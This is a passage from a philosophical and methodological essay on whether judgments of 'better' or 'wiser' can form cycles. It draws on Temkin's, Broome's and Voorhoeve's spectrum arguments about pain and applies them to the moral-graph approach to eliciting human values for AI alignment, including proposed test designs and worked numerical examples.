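The software chose stories close to the participant's own card, so the real chance was higher. If the arrows lay within 17 groups of five values and each person's stories all came from one group, about 40 participants would have judged a complete triple. They would have answered each question only once, so any cycle could have come from a slip or a shift of attention, as it could have for May's students. The published graph pools everyone's votes, so it does not show whether any individual was consistent.

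Tversky's pattern also matters for the graph because PageRank passes votes along a chain of steps as if everyone who accepted the steps would accept a direct jump from the first value to the last. People who follow the small-differences rule accept each short step but reject the long jump. On a long chain, small losses could add up to a loss the voters would reject.

### A design that repeats the questions

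To find out whether individuals judge in cycles, researchers would have to ask the same people to make the same three comparisons several times and keep each round's answers together. Suppose a rater judges all three pairs in each of ten rounds and slips on 20% of answers, with slips equally likely on every pair. The next table shows how often the rater would endorse a particular cycle in full.

| The rater's underlying view | Full cycle in one round | Full cycle in at least 4 of 10 rounds |
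|---|---|---|
| Circular | 51% | 85% |
| One consistent ranking | At most 13% | At most 3% |
| Ana's, Ben's or Chloe's ranking, changing between rounds | 13% | 3% |
| Ana's, Ben's or Chloe's ranking, changing between answers | 22% | 15% |

Four full cycles in ten rounds would therefore be good evidence of a circular view, unless the rater's ranking changes within a round. Each round should fit into one short sitting to make such changes less likely. Unrelated questions should separate the three comparisons so that raters do not notice the cycle and correct it.

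Memory is a bigger problem with stories than with gambles, because people who recognise a story may repeat their earlier answer. The rounds should be days apart, and each should use a new situation within the same context. Raters should also be able to answer that neither value is wiser. Rose's results suggest that forced choices create cycles among options people find equal, and for a similar reason Regenwetter and colleagues recommend against them in future tests.

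The cards should include some sets designed to produce a cycle in a predicted direction, such as a series that becomes slightly less frank and clearly kinder at each step. Other sets should be random, because designed sets can show that cycles are possible but not how common they are. The researchers should keep consistent raters, or at least report how many they excluded. Fifty people judging one set each for ten rounds would give 1,500 answers, as many as the trial could have collected.

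## Could "better than" itself run in a circle?

In the explanations so far, cycles come from the people judging. A group combines different rankings, or one person slips, changes criteria or ignores small differences. The options might still have a correct order that careful judges would find. But a few philosophers think that B could really be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C, so someone who judges in a circle may not be making a mistake.

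Rachels (1998) grants that transitivity has great intuitive appeal but argues against it. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, credits Rachels with the first argument of this type and has developed many others. Their best-known examples concern pain, which is easier to reason about than wisdom because it varies in two obvious ways, intensity and duration.

### Small steps from agony to an ache

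A spectrum argument leads from one option to a very different one through small steps that all seem to go in the same direction. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a series from Rachels that starts with A, a year of excruciating agony. B is 100 years of slightly milder pain, and C is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than that. After 25 such steps, the series reaches Z, a mild pain that lasts 10⁵⁰ years.

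Each step seems to be for the worse, because a slight relief hardly makes up for a hundredfold increase in duration. Yet most people would rather have the mild pain than the agony, however long the mild pain lasted. The argument combines four claims:

- a pain is better than one that is only slightly milder but lasts much longer;
- a finite number of such steps leads from agony to mild discomfort;
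- mild discomfort of any duration is better than a year of agony;
- "better than" is transitive.

These claims cannot all be true. The small steps make A better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Z, so by transitivity A is better than Z. But Z is mild discomfort, so it is better than A, and a transitive relation cannot contain such a cycle.

Temkin has asked thousands of people in lecture audiences about the two judgments behind this conflict. He asks whether they would prefer a given pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He also asks them to choose between two very long lives, one with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, followed by a pill that erases the memory of the torture, and one with 16 mosquito bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% choose the shorter pain and over 95% choose the extra mosquito bite.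 If so, at least 90% make both judgments.

But agreeing with a general statement about pain is easier than judging every step in a series. Temkin asks about longer pains without specifying how intense they are or how long they last. Someone may answer with a few years of severe pain in mind and never consider whether a thousand years of a dull headache is better than two thousand years of a slightly duller one.

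Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive, but now claims only that the premises conflict and that giving up any of them has serious drawbacks. He compares this to juggling valuable balls when one has to fall, and wanting to save whichever one is falling. Giving up transitivity would undermine a very common way of choosing. A buyer can find the best of seven cars in six comparisons by rejecting the loser each time, but only if no rejected car could be better than the eventual winner. The moral graph depends on transitivity in a similar way when PageRank passes support along a chain of upgrades.

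### Why the relevant factors might change

Temkin's explanation starts from two views of what makes an outcome good. On the internal aspects view, an outcome's goodness depends only on features of that outcome. We could in principle score each outcome without looking at the alternatives, and the better outcome would have the higher score, so there could be no cycles.

According to the essentially comparative view, which Dancy (2005) summarises in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, the factors that matter for a comparison may vary with the alternatives. When people compare neighbouring pains in the series, they roughly multiply intensity by duration. When they compare the agony with the mild pain, they ask whether either would ruin a significant part of a life, and the total no longer matters much. If each method is right for the pairs it is used on, every verdict in the cycle is correct.

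The same could be true of the series of values cards in which each adviser is slightly less frank and clearly kinder than the one before. Kindness might be the right basis for comparing neighbouring cards, while comparing the first card with the last might depend on whether the adviser still tells the truth at all. Raters could then endorse the whole cycle without overlooking anything.

A utilitarian who simply adds up pain can consistently avoid the cycle by accepting that enough mosquito bites would be worse than two years of torture. Temkin replies that most people refuse to add up small goods and harms this way. For example, they deny that any number of people enjoying one lick of a lollipop could justify an innocent person's years of agony. But *Vaulting Intuition* (Voorhoeve 2013) cites psychological research showing that people undervalue saving very large numbers of people from harm,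 so their refusal to add may partly reflect an inability to imagine the numbers.

Even if the essentially comparative view is right, it does not by itself produce a cycle. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield considers whether a meal's value might depend on which other meals are available. If it does, the meals on any one menu may still have a clear order. When the factors that matter change between comparisons, they create a cycle only if they change in a particular pattern, so Temkin needs examples like the pain series to show that they do. As Temkin says in the more careful passages, the view removes one reason to expect transitivity.

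### Is transitivity part of what "better" means?

The philosopher John Broome thinks that transitivity belongs to the logic of comparatives. If someone told us that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob taller than Cal, and Cal taller than Ann, we would conclude, without measuring anyone, that the speaker had misused the word "taller". "Better" is the comparative of "good" just as "taller" is the comparative of "tall", so on Broome's view a relation that runs in a circle cannot be "better than".

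Temkin accepts that people may use the words this way, but he means something different. For him, A is better than B if, from an impartial point of view, we have most reason to rank A as more desirable, given everything relevant to comparing the two. Whether such reasons can run in a circle depends on what the reasons are, not on how we define "better than". This seems right as far as it goes. If someone has most reason to rank A over B, B over C, and C over A, refusing to call the relation "better than" will not help them choose.

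It also makes Temkin's view hard to act on. Voorhoeve points out that a person who accepts such a cycle and refuses to choose anything worse than an available alternative would have to reject all three options.

Voorhoeve thinks we can avoid such dead ends even if an option's value depends on the alternatives, provided that we describe the options more fully. Suppose we can do only one of three things: save one young person's life, cure 10,000 people of a considerable impairment, or cure several billion people of a very slight one. Someone might choose the 10,000 over the one, the billions over the 10,000, and the one over the billions. This looks like a cycle, but the person may think that very slight impairments count for nothing when a life is at stake. Curing them while someone dies is then a different option from curing them when nobody is in danger. Once we list these separately, the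 four options have an order, from best to worst:

1. curing the billions when no life is at stake;
2. curing the 10,000;
3. saving the one;
4. curing the billions while someone dies.

Temkin objects that this gives up much of what makes transitivity useful, because we can no longer describe each option without knowing its alternatives. Voorhoeve answers that once we know all the alternatives, we can still find the best option by comparing pairs.

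Voorhoeve's solution is hard to apply to a moral graph, because each card is a single point whatever it is compared with. If raters judge a card differently depending on the alternative, the graph merges what Voorhoeve would treat as two options, and a cycle may appear. Pooling arrows from different contexts has the same effect.

### A shortcut that fails over many steps

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore trace such cycles to a shortcut like the small-differences rule that Tversky studied. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the respect in which they are similar and decide by the other.

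The philosopher Warren Quinn gave an example of how this can go wrong. Alice wears a device that gives her a constant electric current, set by a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. Each turn adds only slight pain and brings her a lot of money, so she keeps turning. At 1,000 she is in so much pain that she would give back all the money to return to 0.

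Alice mistakenly treated a slight increase in pain as no increase, a thousand times in a row. Setting 0 is painless and setting 1,000 is excruciating, so some of those steps must at least have raised her chance of feeling worse.

People who judge Rachels's series may make the same mistake. Neighbouring pains differ greatly in duration but only slightly in intensity, so people attend mostly to duration and give too little weight to the drop in intensity. When people compare the agony with the mild pain, Voorhoeve expects them to give duration too little weight, because studies have found that people tend to do this unless something draws their attention to how long a pain lasts. Both errors would help to create a cycle.

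Temkin replies by asking whether Voorhoeve would really choose four years of pain at an intensity of −596 over two years at −597. Few people would, and the difference in intensity would have to be extremely important to justify it. But if the duration doubles with each step this small, it exceeds the age of the universe after 33 steps, when the pain is still at −564. Nobody can have reliable intuitions about lives of that length.

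Temkin also suggests a shorter series, by analogy with height. Seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man to a very tall one, so perhaps seven small steps could lead from one year of torture to 128 years of mosquito bites. Voorhoeve objects that Temkin does nothing to support the analogy. If only seven steps separate torture from a mosquito bite, each step has to bring considerable relief, and it is no longer obvious that doubling the duration outweighs that relief.

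Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that Alice compare every setting with a distant one instead of with its neighbour. For each setting, she could ask what payment for staying at setting 0 would seem just as good to her as moving there. The better the setting, the larger the payment would have to be, and she would pay to avoid a very painful one. This gives each setting a price. Prices cannot form a cycle, so the exercise would produce an order even if Temkin were right, and it cannot show by itself that "better than" is transitive. Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend that she repeat it from other starting points and check the results against direct choices between distant settings. If the orders kept disagreeing however carefully she judged, that would count in Temkin's favour.

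### One series in numbers

A formula shows how steps that look alike can differ in their effect. Suppose a pain of intensity *i* that lasts *t* years has a badness of *i* × *t*/(*t*+1). The fraction is 1/2 after one year and approaches 1, so each additional year adds less badness than the one before. The sequence starts with an intensity of 100 for one year, and each step reduces the intensity by a tenth and doubles the duration.

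| Intensity | Years | Badness | Compared with the previous pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 | |
| 90 | 2 | 60 | Worse |
| 81 | 4 | 64.8 | Worse |
| 72.9 | 8 | 64.8 | Equally bad |
| 65.6 | 16 | 61.75 | Less bad |
| 59.0 | 32 | 57.3 | Less bad |
| 53.1 | 64 | 52.3 | Less bad |
| 47.8 | 128 | 47.5 | Less bad |

Every step makes the pain a tenth milder and twice as long, but the result stops being worse when the duration goes from four years to eight. To outweigh the relief, doubling the duration must increase the fraction *t*/(*t*+1) by more than a ninth. Doubling increases it by a third from one year and by a fifth from two years. From four years the increase is exactly a ninth, and from any longer duration it is smaller. Once the pain lasts nine years, no extension can outweigh making it a tenth milder.

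The 128 years of milder pain in the last row are less bad than the year of agony in the first. Someone who judged each step by its description alone would conclude that the 128 years are far worse, and would see a cycle that isn't in the scores.

The formula is not a realistic theory of pain, since it makes endless agony only twice as bad as one year of it. But the argument does not depend on the details. Replacing *t*+1 with *t*+20 would move the break from four years to 80. Any set of scores that makes endless mild discomfort less bad than a year of agony must contain a step that does not make things worse. That step could fall among mild pains, where it is easier to accept.

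Temkin could fairly reply that giving every pain its own score assumes the internal aspects view. The formula therefore shows only that someone can hold the popular view of agony and mosquito bites, accept many of the small steps, and still have a consistent ranking. It does not prove that "better than" is transitive.

Binmore and Voorhoeve made a related objection in 2003. According to Carlson, they compared the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, because a series can keep descending without reaching the bottom. The formula can produce such a series if the reductions get smaller.

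| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 80 | 3 | 60 |
| 70 | 9 | 63 |
| 65 | 64 | 64 |

Each pain is milder, longer and worse than the one before. But a pain's badness is always less than its intensity, so any later pain must have an intensity above 64 to be worse than the last one in the table. The series can therefore continue forever without reaching a mild pain.

Carlson replies that a small change repairs the argument. It may be true that for every pain, a longer duration would outweigh some small reduction in intensity. Rachels and Temkin need the stronger claim that the same small reduction works for every pain, because steps of a fixed size do reach the bottom of the intensity scale. Carlson finds this claim just as plausible, and adds that people can probably distinguish only a finite number of intensities, so the steps cannot keep shrinking.

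Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, doubts that intuition can support the stronger claim, because the two claims differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". He mainly targets the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that some vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a large population of very happy people. A series of populations, each larger and slightly less happy than the last, seems to lead to that conclusion. Broome answers that there may be a level of wellbeing below which no number of people would be better than the original population. A series of fixed steps would have to cross that level, and the step that crosses it could not be an improvement.

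In the formula, the corresponding level is an intensity of 50, since no pain at or below it can be as bad as the year of agony. Broome can block the argument without appealing to vagueness or incomparability. Carlson has shown that the repaired argument is valid, so the remaining dispute is over whether, at some point, a slight reduction in intensity outweighs any increase in duration. Broome believes that it does, while Temkin finds this incredible.

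### Steps without a clear answer

Some philosophers keep transitivity by denying that every comparison has a definite answer. Fanciullo explains in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that Parfit came to think populations with different qualities of life are often only imprecisely comparable. If one population in the series is not definitely better than the one before, transitivity no longer leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

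Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, examine how this solution applies to pain. Two neighbouring pains might be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, or "better than" might be too vague to settle which is better. One step of either kind is enough to break the chain from A to Z.

The steps may all seem clear because some options are, as Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest, only "almost better" than their neighbours, and this relation is not transitive. Suppose there are 25 reasonable ways to weigh intensity against duration, and one pain is definitely worse than another only if it is worse on all 25. Each of the 25 steps in Rachels's series might be for the worse on 24 of them, with a different exception at each step. That is close enough to unanimity to make every step seem certain, yet the mild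 pain could still be better than the agony on all 25. This is a Condorcet cycle with ways of weighing in place of voters.

Temkin accepts that goodness may be imprecise, but he can reply that the audiences agreed almost unanimously that the longer pain is worse, and did not find the two hard to compare. The "almost better" account explains their confidence but implies that it is partly mistaken.

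Handfield and Rabinowicz identify a further difficulty. If no duration of mild pain is worse than the agony, an ordinary gap in comparability is not enough, because lengthening the milder pain could close it. At some step, the gap must remain however long the milder pain lasts, which they call radical incommensurability. Otherwise, someone could lengthen the pains until every step was definitely for the worse, and the argument would work again.

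But those who assign scores face much the same problem. Under the formula, nine years of a pain is already so bad that a pain a tenth milder could not be worse, however long it lasted. Broome makes a related point about populations. A gap in comparability can last only where larger numbers no longer make up for lower quality of life, and that alone blocks the conclusion, without any gap. Incomparability may still describe some hard comparisons correctly, but its defenders must still accept the claim that Temkin finds hardest to believe.

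### From something bad to something good

Nebel (2018) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* that accepting such cycles has even worse consequences than giving up transitivity. Nebel describes 26 lives, A to Z, that combine pleasure and pain. Life A has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. From each life to the next, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. Life Z has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain.

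Anyone who accepts the steps in Rachels's series should find each of these lives worse than the one before, since it has much less pleasure and much more pain. But anyone who thinks no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony, and no amount of mild pleasure is as good as ecstasy, should also find Z better than A. They should even think A is bad overall and Z is good.

Nebel then adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. A is bad and B is worse than A, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad too, and so on down to Z. But Z was supposed to be good. The argument never assumes transitivity, so rejecting transitivity does not avoid the contradiction.

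Temkin answers that not all adjectives work this way. If we start with a head that has plenty of evenly spread hair, and repeatedly make the hair a little less even while adding many more hairs, each change seems to make the head hairier. But eventually the head has a large bald spot and no longer counts as hairy. Temkin concludes that we use different criteria for "hairy" and "hairier than", and that the same might be true of "bad" and "worse than".

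Nebel finds it hard to believe that the number of hairs could matter to whether a head is hairier but not to whether it is hairy. The idea is even stranger when applied to reasons, because it would mean that someone could have strong reason to want one outcome and even stronger reason to want another, without having strong reason to want the second. Nebel seems to have the stronger argument. We use "good" and "better" to guide the same choices, and the example of hair does not explain why something should matter to one but not the other.

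Nebel's example is also a problem for those who think some steps are imprecise. Some philosophers, including Ruth Chang, hold that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. But if A is bad and B is comparable to it and not bad, B must be better than A. So if B is only on a par with A, B is bad too, and the reasoning continues down the series.

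Nebel tentatively suggests that the series works like the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, also thinks that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis, although spectrum arguments differ in form from the heap paradox. Broome replies that the break can be sharp and still be hard to find. For example, each coin in a row might be lighter than the one before, but by too little for any scale to tell neighbours apart. The coins stop weighing more than the average at an exact point in the row, but nobody could say where.

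### How to read a cycle in moral judgments

Assuming that a cycle in raters' judgments contains a wrong arrow means taking a side in this dispute. If Temkin is right, the cycle may accurately record which value is wiser in each pair. If Broome is right about comparatives, at least one arrow is mistaken or the raters did not all mean the same thing by "wiser". A third possibility is that the raters chose between values by preference and the cycle reflects those preferences. Andreou (2019) argues in *Better than* that "better than" may be free of cycles even if rational preferences are not.

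Several of the explanations predict the same kind of cycle, in which one large reversal closes a long chain of small steps. They differ in their predictions of how raters would respond to further questions.

| Explanation | What further questions should reveal |
|---|---|
| The relevant factors change with the pair (Temkin) | Careful raters keep every judgment after learning of the cycle, and give different reasons for neighbouring values than for the two ends |
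| Raters ignore small differences (Voorhoeve and Binmore) | Raters change their minds about some neighbours after comparing each value with a distant one |
| Some step is not an improvement (Broome) | Careful raters reject a step, perhaps without agreeing on which one |
| Some steps are imprecise (Parfit, Handfield and Rabinowicz) | Raters choose "neither" or "not sure" at some steps if they have the option |

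According to Voorhoeve and Binmore, Tversky's participants typically thought they had made a mistake when they learned that their choices were circular. This favours Temkin's critics, at least for gambles and job applicants. But people might also call a correct cycle a mistake if they have learned that consistency is a virtue, so researchers should ask them which judgment they would change and why.

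Nebel's principle offers another check that does not assume transitivity. If one value is wise and another is wiser, the second should be wise too, as long as the context and the standard stay the same. So either every value in a cycle is wise or none is. Researchers could ask raters whether each value in the cycle is wise for an adviser to hold. If they call patient listening wise and frank counsel foolish in the same context, at least one arrow in the cycle is probably wrong. Keeping every arrow would require accepting Temkin's point about hair.

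The one cycle in the moral graph trial was small, so it does not fit the pattern of a long chain. Temkin's view also allows short cycles, if a different factor is decisive for each pair. In the example about distress, the decisive factor might be comfort for frank counsel versus listening, progress for listening versus independence, and knowledge of the facts for independence versus frank counsel. The cycle would be accurate only if each factor were the right basis for its comparison. But the raters read stories that GPT-4 had written around a particular lesson, and they may have judged each pair by what its story emphasised. A cycle that persisted with new stories and different lessons would be much better evidence for Temkin's view.

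## Does the moral graph's definition of "wiser" rule cycles out?

Philosophers may disagree about whether "better than" can form a cycle, but the moral graph uses a narrower relation, "wiser than", with its own definition. If that definition excludes cycles, any cycle in the graph must come from raters misapplying it or from pooling their votes. Read strictly, the definition does exclude cycles, but the upgrades in the trial do not fit that reading.

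According to Klingefjord and colleagues, a person considers one value wiser than another in a context if, after learning to choose by the first, "they no longer need to choose by" the second. This can happen because the first value clarifies what mattered in the second or balances it with other important values.

Without these reasons, the definition would not determine which of two values is wiser. Each value could make the other unnecessary, just as someone with either a car or a train pass may not need the other. Whether cycles are possible therefore depends on what counts as clarifying or balancing.

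### If the wiser value covers everything

The Meaning Alignment Institute started with a stricter definition. In its 2023 design, one value is more comprehensive than another if someone who considers the first doesn't also need to consider the second, for instance because the first contains the second.

Suppose a wiser value must cover every concern that the old one covered, and at least one more. This relation is transitive, because if B covers all of A's concerns and C covers all of B's, then C covers all of A's. It also cannot form a cycle, because the number of concerns rises with every step, and a path that returned to A would require A to cover more concerns than it does.

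The rule that gives this guarantee would leave most pairs of values unranked when there are many concerns. Suppose there are *n* concerns, and each card independently has an even chance of covering each one. The probability that one of two cards covers everything the other does and more is 2[(3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ]. This is 59% for 3 concerns, 11% for 10 and 0.6% for 20.

The move from discipline to curiosity would not qualify either. The discipline card lists inspiring examples, role models, strategies and a sense of achievement. The curiosity card lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. The lists share no items. Only GPT-4's story connects the two values, by treating both as routes to achievement.

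That connection fits badly with the rule that a values card must leave out anything that matters only as a means. If discipline was only a means to achievement, it should not have been on a card. If it also mattered for its own sake, the move to curiosity gives something up. The upgrade still makes sense if the person discovers that discipline never mattered in itself, but that corrects the old value rather than just adding to it.

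### Three upgrades that lead back to the start

On a looser reading, the new value has to keep only what turned out to be central to the old one. This makes cycles possible. Suppose truth, comfort and independence all matter when advising someone in distress, and each of three cards honours two of them:

- "kind honesty" honours truth and comfort;
- "gentle encouragement" honours comfort and independence;
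- "straight coaching" honours independence and truth.

An adviser who tells people hard truths kindly might realise that the kindness was what helped, and that it helps most when people then find their own way, and so switch to gentle encouragement. The adviser might next decide that encouragement was meant to get people back on their feet, which they can't do without the facts, and switch to straight coaching. After some of that, the adviser might conclude that people needed the truth but take it in only from someone who comforts them, and return to telling hard truths kindly.

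| Move | What the old value was really about | What the new value adds | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind honesty to gentle encouragement | Comfort | Independence | Truth |
| Gentle encouragement to straight coaching | Independence | Truth | Comfort |
| Straight coaching to kind honesty | Truth | Comfort | Independence |

Each move seems to clarify what mattered in the old value and to balance it with a concern missing from that value. Together, the moves form a cycle. The adviser has not contradicted the definition, because it depends only on what was important about the value being left behind, which can differ from card to card.

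The cycle disappears if raters must use one list of what matters for all three comparisons. Truth, comfort and independence are all on the list, so every move from one card to another loses something important and none is an upgrade. The three cards stay unranked, and only a card that covers all three concerns could be wiser than any of them.

Even this strict rule prevents cycles only in one person's judgments, and each arrow records the judgment of a majority. If raters see different concerns in the same cards, their majorities can form a Condorcet cycle even if each rater applies the rule consistently.

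### A gain in wisdom or a shift in focus?

Klingefjord and colleagues try to exclude moves that only swap one concern for another, so they count the move from curiosity to a healthy family environment as a shift in focus. But a move between discipline and curiosity can be a gain in wisdom, because both serve the same good.

This distinction would prevent cycles if every upgrade in a context served the same good and each new value served it better, because the values could then be ranked by how well they serve that good. But GPT-4 works out what two values are "really about" separately for each pair. It might treat discipline and curiosity as being about achievement, curiosity and family life as being about the child's happiness, and family life and discipline as being about a sense of responsibility. A story could then present each move as a gain, including the last, from family life back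 to discipline.

GPT-4's question also assumes that the two values have something in common, and a general enough answer will always fit. For example, almost any two values contribute to a good life, and if that counts as a shared good, no move is a shift in focus. The distinction needs a limit on how general the shared good may be, but Klingefjord and colleagues do not set one. A rater who reads a single story can't see that the next story relies on a different good.

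### Correcting an error

Klingefjord and colleagues take the idea of clarification from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor argues that reason can settle a moral dispute without a standard that both sides already accept, because we can often show directly that moving from one position to the other corrects an error.

In one of Taylor's examples, Joe resents Anne and assumes that nobody can both love and resent the same person, so he is unsure whether he loves her. Once he sees that people can feel both, he is confident that he loves her, because he reached this view by clearing up a confusion. In another example, Pete treats his family badly because he half believes that they owe him more as the eldest child. He would never have defended this belief openly, and he stops believing it once he recognises it.

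On the usual view, we assess two positions separately and then compare the results. Because each assessment is fixed, the comparisons cannot form a cycle. Taylor reverses this order for cases like Joe's, where we trust the new position because we know that the move to it was a gain. Like Temkin's comparative view, his account removes one reason to expect transitivity.

Taylor rules out a cycle of two values, because on his account a move counts as a gain only if nobody can tell an equally plausible story about the reverse move. The upgrade from discipline to curiosity has not passed this test, since a story of moving from curiosity to discipline is just as easy to write.

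Longer cycles are harder to exclude. Taylor claims that the new position is better than the old one, whatever turns out to be true. He addresses this argument to people who hold the old position, and "nothing need follow from this for the holders of third, independent positions." A later position may replace the new one, but Taylor does not discuss whether it must also be better than the original.

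If each move removed an error and never introduced another, the last value in a chain would have to be better than the first. The number of errors would fall with every step, just as the number of concerns rises when each value covers everything in the one before it. Correcting one oversight can cause another, though. The adviser who moves from kind honesty to gentle encouragement learns to respect independence but stops telling people hard truths.

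Taylor's examples suggest that one person would rarely complete a cycle. To return to kind honesty, the adviser would have to forget the first lesson, about independence. Pete would have to believe again that his family owes him more. People who remember what they learned would probably notice the reversal. In the trial, however, each story had a new narrator who had no memory of the other stories' lessons. Taylor therefore gives some support to chaining for a person who takes every step and remembers each lesson, but much less for a voter who has endorsed only one step.

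### More comprehensive values

The idea of balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) asks how people can weigh considerations as different as a meal's cost, taste and healthfulness. Chang answers that they rely on a more comprehensive value, often unnamed, which has these considerations as parts and determines how much each one counts. For example, philosophical talent includes both originality and historical sensitivity, and explains why impressive originality outweighs a banal sense of history.

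Talk of parts suggests that one value includes another, and nothing can be part of one of its own smaller parts. But Chang uses comprehensive values to compare options, such as two job candidates. Unlike the moral graph, Chang's paper does not rank a comprehensive value above its parts.

The same considerations can also have different weights depending on what matters in a situation, even when the immediate circumstances are the same. Suppose only you can save a child in Bangkok, and doing so requires some sacrifice. Normally, a greater sacrifice makes the duty to help count for less. But if what matters is going beyond the call of duty, a greater sacrifice makes helping count for more.

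A chain of upgrades is less likely to form a cycle if the same comprehensive value governs every step. Okapal, who criticises Chang's view, summarises it as saying that each choice situation has one comprehensive value. But a context label in the moral graph can cover many situations, so neighbouring arrows may rest on different comprehensive values.

Chang also denies that every list of considerations forms a comprehensive value. With a genuine one, people can be wrong about how much each part should count. Someone could assign weights to the usefulness of a corkscrew, the beauty of an equation and the taste of sea urchin sushi, but nobody could get those weights wrong, so Chang calls such a combination a "Frankenstein" imposter.

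This requirement would stop a card from winning just by listing every concern anyone has mentioned, but it weakens the guarantee against cycles. Two cards can balance the same concerns differently. If wisdom depends on how well a card balances concerns, counting them cannot show which of the two is wiser, or rule out a cycle among three such cards.

### When neither value is better

Chang argues in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that two options can be on a par, rejecting the standard view that one must be better than, worse than or equally as good as the other. Carlson's *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* lists some of Chang's possible examples, including Mozart and Michelangelo, or an afternoon at a museum and an afternoon spent hiking.

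A small improvement shows how parity differs from equality. If the museum and the hike were equally good, adding a free coffee to the museum visit would make it better than the hike. Many people, however, would still find neither better. The visit with coffee is better than the visit without it, but the hike is on a par with both.

Parity therefore doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. Suppose curiosity is wiser than discipline, and family life is on a par with curiosity. Family life could be wiser than discipline or on a par with it, so the graph should not include an arrow between them unless people have compared the two directly.

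Parity can also make a cautious-sounding rule produce a cycle. Hedden examines the principle that one thing is better overall than another if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone else. If some things are on a par, "not worse" is weaker than "at least as good", and the principle produces cycles. Hedden concludes that the principle is false.

The same problem can arise with values cards. Suppose a card can handle each concern in a basic way, in a slightly improved version of that way, or in a different way that is on a par with both.

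| Card | Truth | Comfort | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Basic | Different | Improved |
| B | Improved | Basic | Different |
| C | Different | Improved | Basic |

B handles truth better than A, C handles comfort better than B, and A handles independence better than C. In each pair, the two cards are on a par on the other two concerns. A rater who calls a card wiser whenever it is better on some concern and worse on none would endorse the whole cycle, although every card addresses all three concerns.

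GPT-4's notes for the discipline story come close to this pattern. In them, the sense of achievement becomes more fulfilling, while guiding people towards their passions replaces the strategies for instilling discipline. Requiring the new value to be at least as good on every concern would prevent the cycle among A, B and C, but it would also reject all three upgrades.

Chang chains many small steps together in one argument, but only to show that things are comparable. The argument starts with a sculptor so poor that Mozart is clearly the better artist, then improves the sculptor little by little until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no small improvement could make two comparable artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that "comparable" is vague, and that the argument exploits this vagueness as the paradox of the heap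 does. Even if Chang is right, the argument does not show which artist is better.

### Improvement one step at a time

Edelman and colleagues return to Taylor's and Chang's ideas in *Full-Stack Alignment*. One way they propose to separate values from other signals is to require that a new value be a stepwise, demonstrable improvement on another. It may correct an error or omission, or resolve a conflict. For example, respect for the people one is talking to might explain when honesty should come before tact.

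Their account does not address whether a series of improvements must end in a value better than the first. They want to distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from arbitrary change, and to guard against harmful drift in people's values. Both aims depend on where a series of changes leads, but a cycle could pass a test applied to one step at a time and still make no progress.

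Edelman and colleagues also describe values as densely connected and constituting one another. If two values each help make up the other, neither contains the other in the one-way sense that would rule out a cycle. Edelman and colleagues criticise models that constrain preferences by mathematical properties such as transitivity but record no reasons for those preferences. A moral graph supplies reasons, but the researchers do not show that it is transitive. They list the formal properties of democratic methods for combining values as an open question.

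### What 89% of participants agreed to

Klingefjord and colleagues' evidence for chaining is the survey in which 89% of participants agreed. But their 2024 paper describes the question in two ways, and the 2025 paper describes the result in a third way.

| Account | What 89% agreed to |
|---|---|
| Klingefjord and colleagues, results | Their value was in a fair position between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise |
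| Klingefjord and colleagues, appendix | The winning value deserved to rank ahead of their own less wise one |
| Edelman and colleagues | The process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win |

The difference matters because a winning value may be several arrows away. For example, the "Religious Adherence" card belongs to a branch whose winner is "Faith-anchored personal growth", which gives more weight to a person's own conscience. The appendix refers to the results section for its figure, and the question there was about neighbouring values, so the safer conclusion is that 89% approved of where their value stood among its neighbours. It would be real evidence for chaining if people at the bottom of a long branch had compared their value directly with the winner and endorsed the winner.

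Even unanimous approval of this kind could not rule out a cycle. Suppose the arrows run from frank counsel to listening, from listening to independence, and from independence back to frank counsel. People who hold the listening card see frank counsel below it and independence above it, and may find this fair. People who hold either of the other cards also see one card below theirs and one above, so everyone could approve despite the cycle.

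A better test would have people compare their own value with one that is two, three or four arrows away, without showing them the steps between. If agreement fell as the distance grew, the results would show how many arrows apart two values can be before people stop endorsing one as wiser than the other.

The question put to participants should also match the definition of "wiser". The trial asked whether the person in a story had become wiser, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have used the word differently. Researchers could ask instead whether someone who lives by the new value would still need the old one, and for what. In the example about kind honesty, a rater might answer that the adviser still needs to tell people the truth. Researchers would then know that the new value leaves out part of the old one before they added an arrow to the graph.

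## If the graph is ordered, is wisdom what orders it?

Suppose researchers build a moral graph in which cycles have every chance to appear, and none do. The raters probably shared some standard for comparing values, but the absence of cycles doesn't show that the standard was wisdom. The proof takes two lines:
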